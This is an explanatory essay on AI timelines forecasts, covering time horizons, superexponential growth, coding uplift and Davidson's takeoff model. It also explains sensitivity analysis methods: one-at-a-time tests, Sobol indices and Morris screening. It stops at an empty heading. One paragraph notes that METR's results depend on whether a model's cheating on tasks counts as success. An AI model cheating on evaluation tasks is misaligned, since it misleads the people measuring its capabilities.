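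The argument for an infinite horizon starts from the definition of an 80% horizon, which is the task length at which a system's success rate falls to 80%. If a future system is better than people at coding tasks of every length, its success rate may never fall to 80%, which would make its horizon infinite. An exponentially growing quantity is finite at every date, so a horizon that becomes infinite at some date must have grown faster than exponentially at some point. METR's researchers made the same argument in the paper that introduced their time horizons.

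The AI Futures Project considers three ways the success rate of such a system might vary with task length. It might rise on longer tasks, or fall but level off above 80%, and in either case the horizon would be infinite. Or it might drop below 80% only on extremely long tasks, which would make the horizon enormous but finite. The team thinks one of the infinite cases is substantially more likely, though it does not dismiss the finite one.

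Lifland tests this with a thought experiment about human programmers working at 100 times normal speed. Suppose they can make 100 independent attempts at a task in the time allowed for one, and can tell when they have succeeded. If each attempt has a 2% chance of working, they will succeed about 87% of the time. This would hold for tasks of any length, as long as the chance per attempt never fell much below 2%.

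All of this depends on what task length measures. AI Futures Project uses the time people take, and it requires the AI system to finish as quickly as a typical programmer at the company, using a proportionate share of its computing power. The AI system therefore gets ten years to do a task that takes a person ten years. Others treat length as a measure of difficulty, such as the number of steps. On that view there will always be harder tasks, so an infinite horizon makes little sense.

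A reader who described himself as a physicist raised a different objection under a post by AI Futures Project. He argued that a superhuman system needs only a horizon longer than the work one person could do in a lifetime. If a working life is 40 years, that is 80,000 hours. Reaching that horizon from 15 minutes takes 18.3 doublings, or just under seven years at 4.5 months each, without superexponential growth.

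Kokotajlo answers in a footnote to AI Futures Project's December 2025 post that a one-month horizon ought to mean you are better off hiring a person for tasks much longer than a month. Under exponential growth, there will always be some task length beyond which people are better. He accepts that the trend could instead stay exponential and then jump to infinity, but argues that a forecaster should then be unsure when the jump will come, and the probability that it has already happened should rise fairly smoothly over time.

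Even if the argument about infinity is right, it is little help in predicting the next few years. The forecast depends on how the horizon grows from 15 minutes to 20,000 hours, Lifland's central value. AI Futures Project concedes that growth could stay close to exponential until just before the horizon becomes infinite, but its best guess is that the acceleration will show up earlier.

Its other argument is meant to explain why. Short tasks depend mostly on specialised knowledge, and each new kind of task may require its own. Long tasks depend more on planning, breaking a problem into parts, and noticing and correcting mistakes. People use these skills repeatedly within a project and across many different projects. An AI system that improves at them should therefore get better at many long tasks at once. If so, going from 1,000 years to 2,000 should take less progress than going from one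 minute to two.

titotal had doubted an earlier version of this argument. There are far more tutorials and worked examples for short tasks than for long ones, he wrote, and AI systems learn from such material. In his view an amateur can often do a week-long job by copying code from tutorials, but a year-long job needs somebody with years of experience. AI 2027's curve makes a definite claim here. It implies that going from one month to two takes about 63% as long as going from one day to two. titotal suggested that the authors find an actual measure of difficulty to support claims of this kind. The longer reply has none, so on this point each side is relying on its own sense of how hard long projects are.

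Lifland tried to make his intuition more precise. He estimated how much harder some jumps in the horizon were than others before working out what his answers would imply for *a*. Comparing the jump from one to four hours with the jump from one to four weeks implied an *a* of about 0.07, while comparing weeks with years implied about 0.3. He concluded that the curve was too aggressive at short horizons relative to long ones. He tried other functions but found no similarly simple one that fitted his intuitions better, so the team kept the old form for its next model. It used a median *a* of 0.08; a value of 0.3 would have fitted past data badly.

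By a rough calculation, this mismatch hardly changes the date. If *a* is 0.07 until the horizon reaches one month of work and 0.3 after that, the simple horizon model gives a wait of 33 months for Jurkovic's required horizon and 39 for Lifland's, compared with 29 and 37 on AI 2027's curve. The gap between the two waits also shrinks, from eight months to six. Lifland's intuitions are therefore more consistent with the curve he published than the two values of *a* suggest, although one person's intuitions are weak evidence for either value.

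### What a lower starting point implies

AI Futures Project argues that the nanosecond test does not prove the curve absurd, because the test lowers the starting horizon without also changing the first doubling time. In the team's view, how easily AI systems double their horizon depends on how capable they already are. If today's systems, with a 15-minute horizon, take 4.5 months to double it, less capable systems should take longer. A forecaster who lowers the starting horizon should therefore also lengthen the first doubling, so that the doubling time is still 4.5 months when the curve reaches 15 minutes.

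With *a* at 0.1, each earlier doubling takes about 11% longer than the one that follows it. The first of the 36 doublings from 15 nanoseconds to 15 minutes would take about 16 years, and all 36 would take about 160 years, so the early dates disappear. The 160-year figure isn't credible either, and Lifland says it is unclear what a horizon of even a millisecond would mean.

The argument matters in practice even for much smaller changes, such as halving the starting horizon to 7.5 minutes while keeping everything else the same. On AI 2027's curve, this adds less than a month to the wait for Lifland's required horizon, because the extra doubling comes at the end, where doublings are quick. If a forecaster follows AI Futures Project's advice, the extra doubling comes at the beginning and takes five months.

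That advice applies when AI systems are less capable than the forecaster had thought, but not to every correction to the data. If METR rescored all systems, old and new, at half their previous horizons, the measured doubling time would still be 4.5 months. The forecaster would have no reason to lengthen the doubling time, but would need to consider whether to halve the required horizon too.

### The two curves in AI Futures Project's models

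Lifland changed how the model handled the growth curve in his May 2025 update, shortly before titotal's critique appeared. The original model gave superexponential growth a fixed probability from the start of each run. According to Lifland and Jurkovic's appendix, the updated model starts with a lower probability and raises it as the horizon grows. About a quarter of runs are superexponential from the beginning. The change made the horizon method's median forecast five months later.

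Lifland also replaced the fixed value of *a* with a range, which moved the median by only one month. This answers part of titotal's complaint, since omitting the range had little effect on the median, though it probably affected the spread more. In the simple horizon model, values of 0.05 and 0.15 move the date by 14 months in one direction and 9 in the other, so random draws around 0.1 partly cancel in the median but still widen the distribution.

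Research speedups in both AI Futures Project models make even the runs labelled exponential accelerate over calendar time, so the choice of growth curve has less effect. AI Futures Project reports that, with Lifland's inputs at their medians, the original model forecasts a superhuman coder in January 2027 under superexponential growth and September 2028 under exponential growth. That gap is 20 months, compared with 36 months in the simple horizon model. The speedups are greatest late in a run, so they shorten the longer exponential runs more than the superexponential ones.

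In the newer AI Futures Model, the horizon depends on effective compute instead of directly on the calendar. Effective compute is the amount of computation used to train the leading AI system, multiplied by a factor for improvements in algorithms and data. The superexponential curve still has a ceiling, but the ceiling is now an amount of effective compute, so the date depends on how fast companies can reach that amount. Lifland told AXRP that investment and research staff cannot keep growing at their recent rates, and slower growth in either would delay that date even if the curve stayed the same.

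Kokotajlo tested the curve in this model for the December 2025 post. AI Futures Project reports that with his own parameters and a purely exponential trend, an Automated Coder arrives in 2034, five years later than with his usual superexponential trend. When he also used a doubling time of about four months, which he thought described recent progress, the exponential trend gave 2030. Changing this one parameter offset about four of the five years of delay, so the curve does not always matter more than everything else.

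Kokotajlo doubted whether he should have kept his other parameters fixed in this test. He thinks an exponential trend requires interpreting horizons differently, so he would also have to reconsider how long a horizon an Automated Coder needs. The five-year difference measures the effect of changing the curve alone, which he might not do in practice.

AI Futures Project has since said that it should have given superexponential growth more than 45% in the original model, and Lifland told AXRP that he now puts about 90% on it. The two percentages are not directly comparable, because the original 45% all went to *a* = 0.1, while the newer model draws *a* from a wide range that includes values close to zero. If each doubling is only 1% shorter than the last, growth is technically superexponential, but the simple horizon model reaches Lifland's required horizon in 68 months, compared with 73 for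 exponential growth.

Although confidence in the curve has grown, the forecast has not moved earlier. By December 2025, the team's median estimate of the present doubling time had risen from 4.5 months to between 5.5 and 6, and its median *a* had fallen from 0.1 to 0.08. In the simple horizon model, those two changes increase the time needed to reach Lifland's required horizon from 37 months to between 51 and 56.

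### What measurements can settle

In principle, the data should eventually show which curve is right. titotal found that AI 2027's superexponential trajectory, extended backwards with the research speedups included, fitted past horizons poorly. The AI Futures Project traced much of the problem to an error in the code for those speedups. After the fix, the superexponential curve fitted the past much better and the exponential one fitted it worse. Lifland called the good fit luck, since the team had not checked it before publication. He also gives past data limited weight because there are few measurements and the trend could change.

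The doubling time shortened in 2024. In the December 2025 post, Kokotajlo thought superexponential growth was a less likely cause than companies' great expansion of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful attempts at a task. Progress had also sped up on other benchmarks, where he had no reason to expect superexponential growth. He expected growth to slow again because companies could not keep expanding reinforcement learning at the same pace once it took up most of their training computation. He still considered it plausible, though not likely, that the faster growth was the upturn that the superexponential theory predicts a year or two before horizons become infinite.

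With AI 2027's central values, measurements from 2026 are only weak evidence for one curve over the other. By June 2026, 15 months after the starting point, the exponential curve gives an 80% horizon of about 2.5 hours and the superexponential curve about 3.6 hours, before any research speedups. These horizons differ by a factor of 1.4, less than the factor of two by which METR's selection of tasks often shifts a horizon. The curves don't differ by a factor of four until about April 2027, when the exponential curve gives 11 hours and the superexponential curve gives 44 hours, which is longer than any of METR's tasks.

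How METR scores cheating matters more over this period than the choice of curve. If cheating counts as failure, GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% horizon is slightly shorter than Claude Opus 4.6's from earlier in the year, and growth seems to have stalled. If cheating counts as success, growth looks far faster than under either curve.

Lifland described to AXRP a test that can be run before the growth curves separate. If AI systems are becoming especially good at the skills that long tasks need, their success rates should fall less steeply as tasks get longer, and METR's fitted success curves should become flatter. In 2026 he said this was "maybe not happening yet". Flatter curves would not be conclusive, because occasional failures on trivial tasks also flatten them.

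In an AXRP interview, Daniel Filan asked Lifland whether someone with other intuitions could fit the past data just as well and have the horizon reach infinity in 2045. Lifland replied that timelines forecasts will unavoidably depend on people's intuitions until there is a trend that more people agree how to extend. However, a later date for infinity would change the forecast less than it might seem. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the horizon reaches infinity in January 2045 when *a* is about 0.019, and the simple horizon model still reaches Lifland's 20,000 hours in mid-2030.

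## Changing one parameter at a time

Kokotajlo tested an exponential trend by changing one parameter of the AI Futures Model and leaving the others alone. One-at-a-time analysis repeats this kind of test for every parameter. The modeller first runs the model with every parameter at its central value, usually the median, to get a base case. They then run it with one parameter set low and again with it set high, record the output each time, and return the parameter to its central value before changing the next. A model with ten parameters needs only 21 runs.

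### A model with three parameters

In August 2026 Kokotajlo and his colleagues published a forecast that relies mainly on coding uplift, the factor by which AI assistance speeds up programmers' work. They had become dissatisfied with time horizons, partly because it was unclear what horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They were less uncertain about how much uplift an Automated Coder would provide. They also expected uplift to grow somewhat superexponentially, but thought the superexponential growth mattered much less for uplift than for horizons.

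The full version of the forecast is complicated, so they also gave a simple one:

*T* = *d* × log₂((*R* − 1) / (*u* − 1))

Here *u* is the present uplift, *R* is the uplift at the Automated Coder milestone, and *d* is the doubling time of uplift minus one. The model subtracts one because an uplift of 1x means AI gives no help. Kokotajlo's medians were a present uplift of 2x, an uplift of 20x at the milestone, and a doubling time of five months. Uplift minus one must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. Starting from August 2026, that gives May 2028.

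The evidence that Kokotajlo weighed in choosing these medians suggests several other values. Each row below changes one of them.

| Parameter changed | Median | Alternative | Wait (months) | Change from 21 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present uplift | 2x | 1.04x | 44 | +23 |
| Present uplift | 2x | 4x | 13 | −8 |
| Doubling time | 5 months | 3.5 months | 15 | −6 |
| Uplift at Automated Coder | 20x | 32x | 25 | +4 |

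The lowest figure for present uplift comes from a METR study, which found that AI sped programmers up by between 1.04x and 1.2x. METR thought these results were too low because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. Kokotajlo treats 1.04x as something like a lower bound. The 4x figure is the geometric mean of answers to an internal Anthropic survey in April 2026, and he thinks the company's employees probably overestimate their uplift.

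Anthropic's surveys are also the source of the 3.5-month doubling time. The reported uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, so uplift minus one grew twelvefold, which implies a doubling time of about two months. But the later survey followed Claude Mythos Preview, which was ahead of Anthropic's long-term trend in capabilities. Kokotajlo's team corrected for this by using the date when the trend would have reached that level, and got about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo's own median is longer, partly because he defers to Lifland and to Ryan Greenblatt, another AI researcher, who both have the impression that uplift is growing more slowly.

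The 32x requirement is the median result from the full AI Futures Model. Kokotajlo chose a lower number because that model doesn't account for companies using AI on coding tasks that AI does less efficiently than people.

### Ranking the parameters

Modellers usually show such results in a tornado chart. Each parameter gets a horizontal bar that runs from the earliest to the latest output its settings produce. A vertical line marks the base case. The longest bar goes at the top and the shortest at the bottom, so the chart looks like a funnel. For the uplift model, the bars would be 31 months long for present uplift, 6 months for the doubling time and 4 months for the requirement.

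This ranking depends heavily on the settings. One end of the top bar is a lower bound that Kokotajlo considers too pessimistic, while the doubling time has no slow setting. If the analyst adds a slow setting of 7.1 months, which is proportionally as far above the median as 3.5 months is below it, the bar for the doubling time runs from 15 to 30 months. If they also replace 1.04x with 1.7x, Greenblatt's private estimate of uplift for AI research and development as a whole, the bar for present uplift shrinks to about 10 months, from 13 to 24. The doubling time then moves to the top of the chart, even though the equation and the base case have not changed.

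A fairer comparison would use equally probable settings, such as the 10th and 90th percentiles of each parameter's distribution. The chart would still understate a parameter's effect if overconfident judgment had made its distribution too narrow.

Elasticity is the percentage change in the output for a 1% change in an input, so it doesn't require choosing a range for each input. The wait in the uplift model is proportional to the doubling time *d*, so its elasticity to *d* is exactly 1. The elasticity is −0.68 for present uplift and 0.36 for the requirement. The doubling time therefore ranks first by this measure, whereas present uplift ranked first in the original table.

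The two rankings measure different things. Elasticity describes how strongly the equation responds to an input, without accounting for how uncertain that input is. Present uplift has a moderate elasticity, but estimates of uplift range from barely above 1x to 4x. Elasticity can also change with the value of the input. At an uplift of 1.04x it is −4.2, about six times as strong as at 2x, because a small change in uplift is then a large proportion of uplift minus one. METR's range runs only from 1.04x to 1.2x, but its two ends give waits of 44 and 33 months.

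### The Full Takeoff Model

With only three parameters, a reader can see from the equation why each one matters. The Full Takeoff Model has many more, and they affect one another through feedback. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) uses this model to estimate how long AI takeoff would last. Davidson defines takeoff as the period from when AI can automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to when it can automate all of them.

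The model's main quantity is the effective compute in the largest training run, which is the product of how efficient the algorithms are, how much computation a dollar buys, and how many dollars the developer spends. Davidson's best guess was that training an AI system able to do every cognitive task would take 10³⁶ arithmetic operations with 2020 algorithms. The largest run he mentions had used about 3 × 10²⁴.

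A second judged parameter is the gap in effective compute between partial and full automation. He thought full automation would need about 10,000 times as much effective compute as automating 20% of tasks, or four orders of magnitude (factors of ten), but considered anything from one to eight plausible. The evidence was indirect. GPT-3's training run was about 300 times the size of GPT-2's, and he guessed that two more jumps of that size might cross the gap, which suggested about five orders of magnitude. Comparisons of brain size and ability in people and animals suggested about two.

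The gap also fixes the compute needed for every other share of tasks. In the model described in Davidson's longer *Takeoff speeds report*, the step from about 1% of tasks to 20% is half as large, in orders of magnitude, as the step from 20% to 100%. Davidson thought the two steps were about equal, or the lower one larger. But with a larger lower step, some of the wide gaps he wanted to consider would have implied that existing AI systems could already do far more than 1% of tasks, which would have ruled those gaps out. Automating even 1% would have been worth about $500 billion a year, while AI revenue was between $10 billion and $100 billion.

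Returns to research determine how quickly effective compute grows. Davidson estimates that each doubling of cumulative spending on hardware research produces about five doublings of the computation a dollar buys, while each doubling of cumulative spending on software research produces about 1.25 doublings of algorithmic efficiency. The hardware figure comes from fitting a growth model to past data. The software figure rests on much weaker evidence, including an assumption that algorithms for this kind of training double in efficiency only every 2.5 years, although most measurements in particular fields suggested one to two years.

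At each time step, the computer works out which tasks AI can do with the largest training run so far. AI then takes over those tasks in research and in the wider economy, which makes the next training run larger. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* sets out three central equations, for goods and services, hardware research and software research, each of which combines physical capital, human labour and AI. Spending also grows faster once AI can automate about 6% of tasks, because Davidson assumes that investors will notice its economic potential at that point. With every parameter at his best guess, takeoff lasts about five years.

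### Which parameters mattered most

Davidson moved each parameter from a "conservative" setting, which generally makes takeoff slower, to an "aggressive" one, while holding the others fixed. He ranked seven parameters by their importance for the length of takeoff.

| Rank | Parameter | Davidson's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Compute needed for full automation | 10³⁶ operations |
| 2 | Gap between 20% and full automation | 4 orders of magnitude (range 1 to 8) |
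| 3 | Loss from running research in parallel | Doubling the effort gives about 1.6 times the useful input |
| 4 | Returns to software research | 1.25 doublings of efficiency per doubling of cumulative spending |
| 5 | How much easier AI research is to automate than other work | Somewhat easier |
| 6 | How far tasks AI can't do hold back research | Automating half the tasks multiplies output by 2 to 8 |
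| 7 | How far longer thinking can replace training | Cuts the required training run by 1 to 3 orders of magnitude, possibly more |

Epoch AI, which wrote the model's code, describes this as a "superficial sensitivity analysis". It also ranks parameters by their effect on the length of takeoff, and a change that lengthens takeoff can bring full automation earlier. If full automation needs 10³⁶ operations, AI can automate 20% of tasks at 10³² with a gap of four orders of magnitude, or at 10³⁰ with a gap of six. With the wider gap, useful AI systems arrive earlier and have longer to speed up research. Takeoff lasts longer, but it starts so much sooner that full automation also comes earlier. In his trials, Davidson found that narrowing the gap enough to shorten takeoff by two years delayed full automation by about three.

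His comparison with Cotra's biological anchors model gives dates for three pairs of settings, though the biological anchors dates are for a slightly easier milestone.

| Compute for full automation | Gap (orders of magnitude) | Full automation, Full Takeoff Model | Transformative AI, biological anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10³³ | 3 | 2038 | 2043 |
| 10³⁶ | 4 | 2044 | 2050 |
| 10³⁹ | 6 | 2050 | 2062 |

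The 12-year difference between 2038 and 2050 reflects changes in both the compute requirement and the gap. A wider gap brings the date forward, which offsets part of the delay from the higher requirement. If the gap had stayed at four orders of magnitude, the date would have been later than 2050 for 10³⁹ and earlier than 2038 for 10³³, so changing the requirement alone would move the date by more than 12 years.

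Davidson also lowers the requirement while the other parameters vary at random. Moving the median of its distribution from about 10³⁶ to 10³¹ brings the median date of full automation forward from 2043 to 2034 and shortens the median takeoff from 2.9 years to 1.7. Other changes affect the date less. He estimates that assuming faster progress in algorithms would bring it forward by two to five years, and that letting AI systems make up for less training by thinking longer would bring his best guess forward by about five. These dates use his 2023 inputs; a later re-run with newer data put full automation around 2030.

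### Sliders instead of a table

The AI Futures Model has so many parameters that one reader complained of having to trust whoever had estimated them. One of the developers replied that, based on a basic sensitivity analysis, some mattered much more than others. The five main sliders on the AI Futures Project's interactive website control the parameters that most affect the date of full coding automation and the speed of progress afterwards. The remaining parameters are in an advanced section, along with checkboxes that switch off whole features of the model.

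The parameter that makes each horizon doubling easier or harder than the last has one of the largest effects on the forecast. Changing it can reportedly move the arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049, far more than the five-year delay in Kokotajlo's test. The larger range presumably reflects settings at which doublings get harder, as well as different values for the other parameters. Anyone who quotes a parameter's effect in years therefore needs to give the settings compared and the base case.

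Choosing sliders this way is sensible, since most visitors will not look through dozens of inputs. But a parameter that has little effect near the developers' medians may matter a lot to someone who has moved the main sliders a long way, and that person is less likely to find it in the advanced section.

Users of *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's economic model, can run similar tests by changing the requirements for full automation, the returns to research spending, how strongly AI and human work depend on each other, how costly it is to expand capital quickly, and the limits on hardware efficiency. The first three correspond closely to parameters in Davidson's ranking. However, his ranking might not hold for GATE, because a parameter can affect economic output and the length of takeoff differently.

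### What the method misses

Two parameters interact when the effect of one depends on the value of the other. In the simple horizon model, for example, the required horizon matters much less when growth is superexponential, and a tornado chart drawn around the exponential case would not show this.

The parameters interact less strongly in the uplift model. Present uplift and the requirement each change the number of doublings, so their effects on the wait add up. The doubling time multiplies the number of doublings, so its effect depends on both of the others. With a present uplift of 1.04x and a doubling time of 7.1 months, the wait is 64 months, whereas adding their separate effects to the base case would give 54.

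A forecaster may also have a reason to change two parameters together. Both the 4x uplift and the 3.5-month doubling time rely on what Anthropic's employees reported in surveys. A forecaster who trusts those reports should enter both values, which gives a wait of about nine months. The one-at-a-time table shows no wait shorter than 13 months because each row uses the survey-based value for only one of the two parameters.

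Interactions are much stronger in the Full Takeoff Model. The *Takeoff speeds report* compares the length of takeoff with and without the speedup from AI automation in five scenarios.

| Scenario | Takeoff with the speedup (years) | Takeoff without it (years) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium, aggressive | 0.4 | 0.9 | 2.3 |
| Short, best guess | 3.7 | 16.5 | 4.5 |
| Medium, best guess | 5.0 | 14.0 | 2.8 |
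| Long, best guess | 15.7 | 63.6 | 4.1 |
| Medium, conservative | 27.0 | 46.5 | 1.7 |

Switching off the speedup only in the medium best-guess scenario would show that the speedup saves nine years. In the other scenarios, it saves between six months and 48 years.

As with Lifland's starting horizon, moving one parameter alone can produce a combination that nobody believes. Suppose a user of the Full Takeoff Model lowers the requirement for full automation to 10²⁸ operations and leaves the gap at four orders of magnitude. Automating 20% of cognitive tasks then takes only 10²⁴ operations, less than developers had used by 2023, when AI was plainly not doing a fifth of the world's cognitive work. To avoid this problem in his Monte Carlo simulation, Davidson redrew parameters that implied AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of AI research, which lowered the median gap from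 4 orders of magnitude to 3.3. A one-at-a-time analysis doesn't include this check unless the modeller adds it.

In 2010, Andrea Saltelli and Paola Annoni used geometry to show how few of a model's possible parameter combinations the method explores. If every parameter is scaled from −1 at its low setting to 1 at its high setting, the possible combinations of two parameters form a square. The one-at-a-time runs are at the square's centre and the midpoints of its sides, so they all lie within the largest circle that fits inside it. That circle fills 79% of the square. With three parameters, the runs lie within a ball that fills 52% of a cube, and with ten parameters the equivalent figure is 0.25%. The ten-dimensional cube has 1,024 corners, where every parameter is at an extreme, and none of the runs is close to any of them.

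Combinations in the corners are unlikely, but so are combinations near the centre when there are many parameters, so low probability alone is not a reason to ignore the corners. Suppose ten independent parameters each follow a bell curve, and the analyst tests each one at its 10th and 90th percentiles. Only about 0.16% of runs in a Monte Carlo simulation would use a combination as close to the base case as those one-at-a-time settings, because at least a few of the ten parameters will usually be well away from their medians.

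How much this matters depends on the equations. If the effects of the parameters add up, the modeller can work out the results at the corners from runs near the centre. But a one-at-a-time analysis can't show whether the effects add up, since it never changes two parameters at once.

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) varies each parameter in turn while drawing the others at random from their distributions, then plots the median forecast date for each setting. The two parameters that delay automation the most are how steeply the returns to software research diminish and how slowly automation proceeds as AI improves. The others have modest effects. Each point on these plots averages over many combinations, so the result doesn't depend on a single base case. But the averaging can hide an interaction if a parameter brings the date forward in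 some runs and delays it in others. Variance-based methods vary all the parameters together and measure their joint effects.

### When one change at a time is enough

The method takes little effort, and when the output changes, the modeller knows which input caused it. That makes it good for finding mistakes. The 15-nanosecond test of AI 2027's model changed a single number and exposed the ceiling in the superexponential curve. A modeller who doubles a parameter and sees the date move in the opposite direction from what they expected has found either an error in the code or, as with Davidson's gap, something about the model that needs explaining.

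Changing one parameter at a time also helps two people find out why their forecasts differ. They can start from one person's values and replace them with the other's one by one, recording how the forecast date changes at each step. If parameters interact, the size of each change will depend on the order of the replacements, so they should try more than one order.

Finally, the modeller can work out how far a parameter would have to move to change a conclusion. In the uplift model, delaying the Automated Coder until the end of 2029 means a wait of 40 months. With the other two parameters held at Kokotajlo's medians, a 40-month wait would take a doubling time of 9.4 months, a present uplift of 1.07x, or a requirement of 257x. The reader can judge each number without first agreeing on a range. An uplift of 1.07x is within the range that METR's study found, though METR thought those results were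 too low. A requirement of 257x is eight times the full model's median.

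## Varying all parameters together

Global sensitivity analysis changes all the parameters at once, so it can measure the joint effects that a one-at-a-time analysis misses. The analyst runs a Monte Carlo simulation and then divides the spread of the results among the parameters. Most analysts measure the spread by the variance, the average squared distance from the mean, and call the shares Sobol indices.

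### What the indices measure

If an analyst learned the true value of one parameter, the variance of the forecast would usually fall, and a large fall would mean that the parameter mattered a lot. Since nobody knows the true value, the analyst averages over all the values the parameter might have. The first-order index is the share of variance that learning the value would remove on average. Puy, Lo Piano and colleagues (2021), in *sensobol*, a paper about software for such analyses, define it as

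*S*ᵢ = V[E(*y* | *x*ᵢ)] / V(*y*)

Here *y* is the output, *x*ᵢ is the parameter, V is a variance and E is a mean. To approximate E(*y* | *x*ᵢ), the analyst can sort the runs into narrow bins by the value of *x*ᵢ and average the output in each bin. The more these averages differ, the higher the index. METR's plots for its simpler timelines model show something similar, the median forecast date at each setting of a parameter.

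Averages can hide an effect, however. Take a toy model that multiplies two inputs, each equally likely to be −1 or 1. Whichever value the first input has, the average output is zero, so its first-order index is zero, and the same is true of the second. Yet the two inputs together determine the output completely. The total-order index includes joint effects of this kind:

*ST*ᵢ = E[V(*y* | *x*₋ᵢ)] / V(*y*)

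The symbol *x*₋ᵢ stands for every parameter except *x*ᵢ. The index is the share of variance that would remain, on average, if the analyst knew all the other parameters. In the toy model, the index is 1 for both inputs.

A high first-order index marks a parameter worth researching, because better knowledge of it would narrow the forecast. A total-order index near zero means the modeller can fix the parameter anywhere in its range with almost no effect on the forecast. If independent parameters don't interact, their first-order indices add up to 1 and equal their total-order indices.

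### The simple horizon model by hand

If every doubling takes the same time, the simple horizon model is *T* = *d* × *N*, where *d* is the doubling time and *N* is the number of doublings still needed. Lifland and Jurkovic gave *d* an 80% interval of 2.5 to 9 months. A lognormal distribution with that interval has a mean of 5.37 months and a variance of 8.19. Jurkovic's and Lifland's central values for the required horizon imply 10 and 16.3 doublings. If *N* is uniformly distributed between those two values, it has a mean of 13.15 and a variance of 3.31.

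If *d* and *N* are independent, the variance of the wait has three parts:

- from *d* alone, E(*N*)² × V(*d*) = 13.15² × 8.19, or about 1,417
- from *N* alone, E(*d*)² × V(*N*) = 5.37² × 3.31, or about 95
- from their interaction, V(*d*) × V(*N*) = 8.19 × 3.31, or about 27

The total variance is about 1,540, so the standard deviation is 39 months. Dividing each part by the total gives a first-order index of 0.92 for the doubling time and 0.06 for the number of doublings, with 0.02 left for the interaction. The total-order indices are 0.94 and 0.08.

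A forecaster who learned the doubling time exactly could expect the standard deviation to fall from 39 months to about 11, while learning the required horizon exactly would reduce it only to about 38. The required horizon still matters despite its index of 0.06, because at the mean doubling time, going from 10 doublings to 16.3 adds 34 months to the wait. Variance squares distances, so the larger of two sources of uncertainty looks more dominant in variance than in months.

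The result also depends on the judged ranges. The table shows how the indices would change if new data convinced everyone that the doubling time was between 4 and 5 months. It also shows how they would change if *N* reflected Lifland's full 80% interval for the required horizon instead of the gap between the two central values.

| Range for *d* (months) | Range for *N* | Index of *d* | Index of *N* | Interaction | Standard deviation (months) |
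|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 to 9 | 10 to 16.3 | 0.92 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 39 |
| 4 to 5 | 10 to 16.3 | 0.28 | 0.71 | 0.01 | 10 |
| 2.5 to 9 | 9.4 to 23.2 (Lifland) | 0.67 | 0.26 | 0.07 | 57 |
| 4 to 5 | 9.4 to 23.2 (Lifland) | 0.06 | 0.93 | 0.01 | 25 |

Every row uses the same equation, yet the index of the doubling time ranges from 0.06 to 0.92. A parameter can therefore rank low either because the model barely responds to it or because someone was very sure of its value, and a reader can't tell which from the index alone.

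In *Robustness of the Sobol' indices to marginal distribution uncertainty*, Hart and Gremaud (2018) argue that Sobol' indices are useful only to the extent that they are robust to uncertainty about the input distributions. Their *Robustness of the Sobol' indices to distributional uncertainty* (2018) cites earlier work in which changing the distributions altered the ranking. For judged parameters, it therefore makes sense to compute the indices separately for each forecaster's ranges and check whether the same parameters rank highest.

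### How a computer estimates the indices

Few models are simple enough for analysts to calculate the indices by hand. For the rest, they estimate the indices from the model runs, commonly as follows.

1. Draw two separate tables of parameter values, A and B. Each has *n* rows and one column per parameter, so that every row is a complete set of inputs.
2. For each parameter, make a mixed table by copying A and replacing that parameter's column with the one from B.
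3. Run the model on every row of every table.
4. Compare the outputs row by row.

Suppose the first row of A has a doubling time of 3 months and 12 doublings, which gives a wait of 36 months, and the first row of B has a doubling time of 7 months and 15 doublings, which gives 105 months. The mixed row for the doubling time combines B's 7 months with A's 12 doublings, which gives 84 months. Changing only the doubling time therefore adds 48 months to A's wait. The mixed row for the number of doublings combines A's 3 months with B's 15 doublings, which gives 45 months, only 9 more than A's wait.

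For the total-order index, the analyst squares these changes, averages them over all rows, halves the average and divides by the variance of the output:

*ST*ᵢ ≈ Σ [*f*(A) − *f*(mixed)]² / (2*n* × V(*y*))

The first-order index uses pairs of rows that share a single parameter. The mixed row of 84 months and B's row of 105 months both have a doubling time of 7 months, but everything else about them differs. If the doubling time matters by itself, such pairs will tend to be long together or short together across the whole table. One of the formulas that Puy and colleagues list measures this by

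*S*ᵢ ≈ Σ *f*(B) × [*f*(mixed) − *f*(A)] / (*n* × V(*y*))

Subtracting *f*(A) sets a baseline, because A's rows have nothing in common with B's.

With *k* parameters there are *k* + 2 tables, so the procedure takes *n*(*k* + 2) runs. Ten parameters and 1,000 rows need 12,000 runs, which take a little over three hours if each run takes a second and 500 days if each takes an hour. Measuring every interaction separately would be much harder, since the variance of a ten-parameter model has 1,023 separate parts. The total-order index avoids this by combining all the parts that involve a given parameter.

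Puy and colleagues recommend drawing the tables from quasi-random numbers when the analyst doesn't know how the model behaves. These are designed to cover the possible combinations more evenly than random draws do, so fewer rows are usually enough. Other designs place the runs on a grid, but they can also require many runs. *VECMAtk* (2020), which describes a toolkit for testing scientific simulations, reports an analysis of an epidemic simulator that used 15,121 runs for only six parameters.

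### Morris screening

When a model is slow or has dozens of parameters, analysts often begin by finding the parameters that barely affect the output. The statistician Max Morris published the usual method for this in 1991. The computer picks a random combination of parameter values and runs the model. It then changes one parameter by a set step and runs the model again. It keeps that change and does the same with each remaining parameter in turn. Each change in the output, divided by the size of the step, is called an elementary effect. The computer repeats the process from other random starting points.

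Each walk takes *k* + 1 runs. Ten walks through a ten-parameter model take 110 runs, compared with 12,000 for the Sobol indices above. Each step changes only one parameter, but the steps start from many different combinations of values, so the analyst can see whether a parameter's effect depends on the values of the others.

The mean of the absolute elementary effects measures a parameter's overall influence. A plain mean can understate this influence because positive and negative effects cancel. The standard deviation of the elementary effects measures how much a parameter's effect varies across the parameter space. A large standard deviation suggests that the parameter interacts with others or that the model's response to it is curved.

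In the simple horizon model, raising the doubling time from 2.5 to 9 months adds 65 months to the wait if 10 doublings remain and 106 if 16.3 remain. Raising the number of doublings from 10 to 16.3 adds 16 months at the short doubling time and 57 at the long one. The doubling time has the larger effect on average, and the two parameters interact, since the effect of each depends on the value of the other. Analysts use Morris screening to find which parameters can safely stay fixed in a more computationally demanding analysis, but it doesn't give shares of the variance.

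### An epidemic model with 940 parameters

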